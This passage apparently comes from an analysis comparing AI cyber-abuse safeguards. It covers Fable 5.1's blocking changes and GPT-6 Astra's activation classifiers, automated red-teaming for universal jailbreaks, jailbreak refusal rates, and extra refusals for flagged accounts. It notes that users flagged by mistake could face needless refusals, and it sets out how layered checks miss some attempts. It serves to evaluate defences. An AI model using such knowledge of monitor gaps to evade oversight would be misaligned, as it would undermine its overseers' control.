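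Anthropic continues to change what it blocks. According to its September system card for the 5.1 versions, Fable 5.1 is meant to block the same risky cyber exchanges as Fable 5 but allows some searching for software flaws. Any miss rate measured in June therefore applies to an earlier version of the product.

### GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations to detect cyber abuse, and it used automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks that its safeguards should cover. For Astra, it put more work into the base model's refusals. It also made the safeguards better at using context from several conversations, which should help when no single exchange reveals the harm.

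Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests comes from the base model alone, so it doesn't measure how well the classifiers work. Two other results from OpenAI also concern the base model's behaviour. The system card reports that internal and external testers found Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. The safety overview reports safer answers to difficult requests from real traffic and red-teamers, without more needless refusals.

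OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This links two otherwise separate checks, because suspicion about an account can make the base model more cautious. It makes good use of evidence too weak to justify blocking someone, but a legitimate security researcher who is flagged by mistake could face extra refusals across multiple conversations.

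Better refusals also change which attempts the classifiers have to catch. Out of 1,000 attempts like those in OpenAI's tests, Sol would leave 410 for the other layers to catch and Astra would leave 85. Those 85 are probably harder to recognise than the average attempt, so the classifiers may miss a larger share of them. But the combined system would still be safer with Astra than with Sol unless the classifiers missed nearly five times as large a share.
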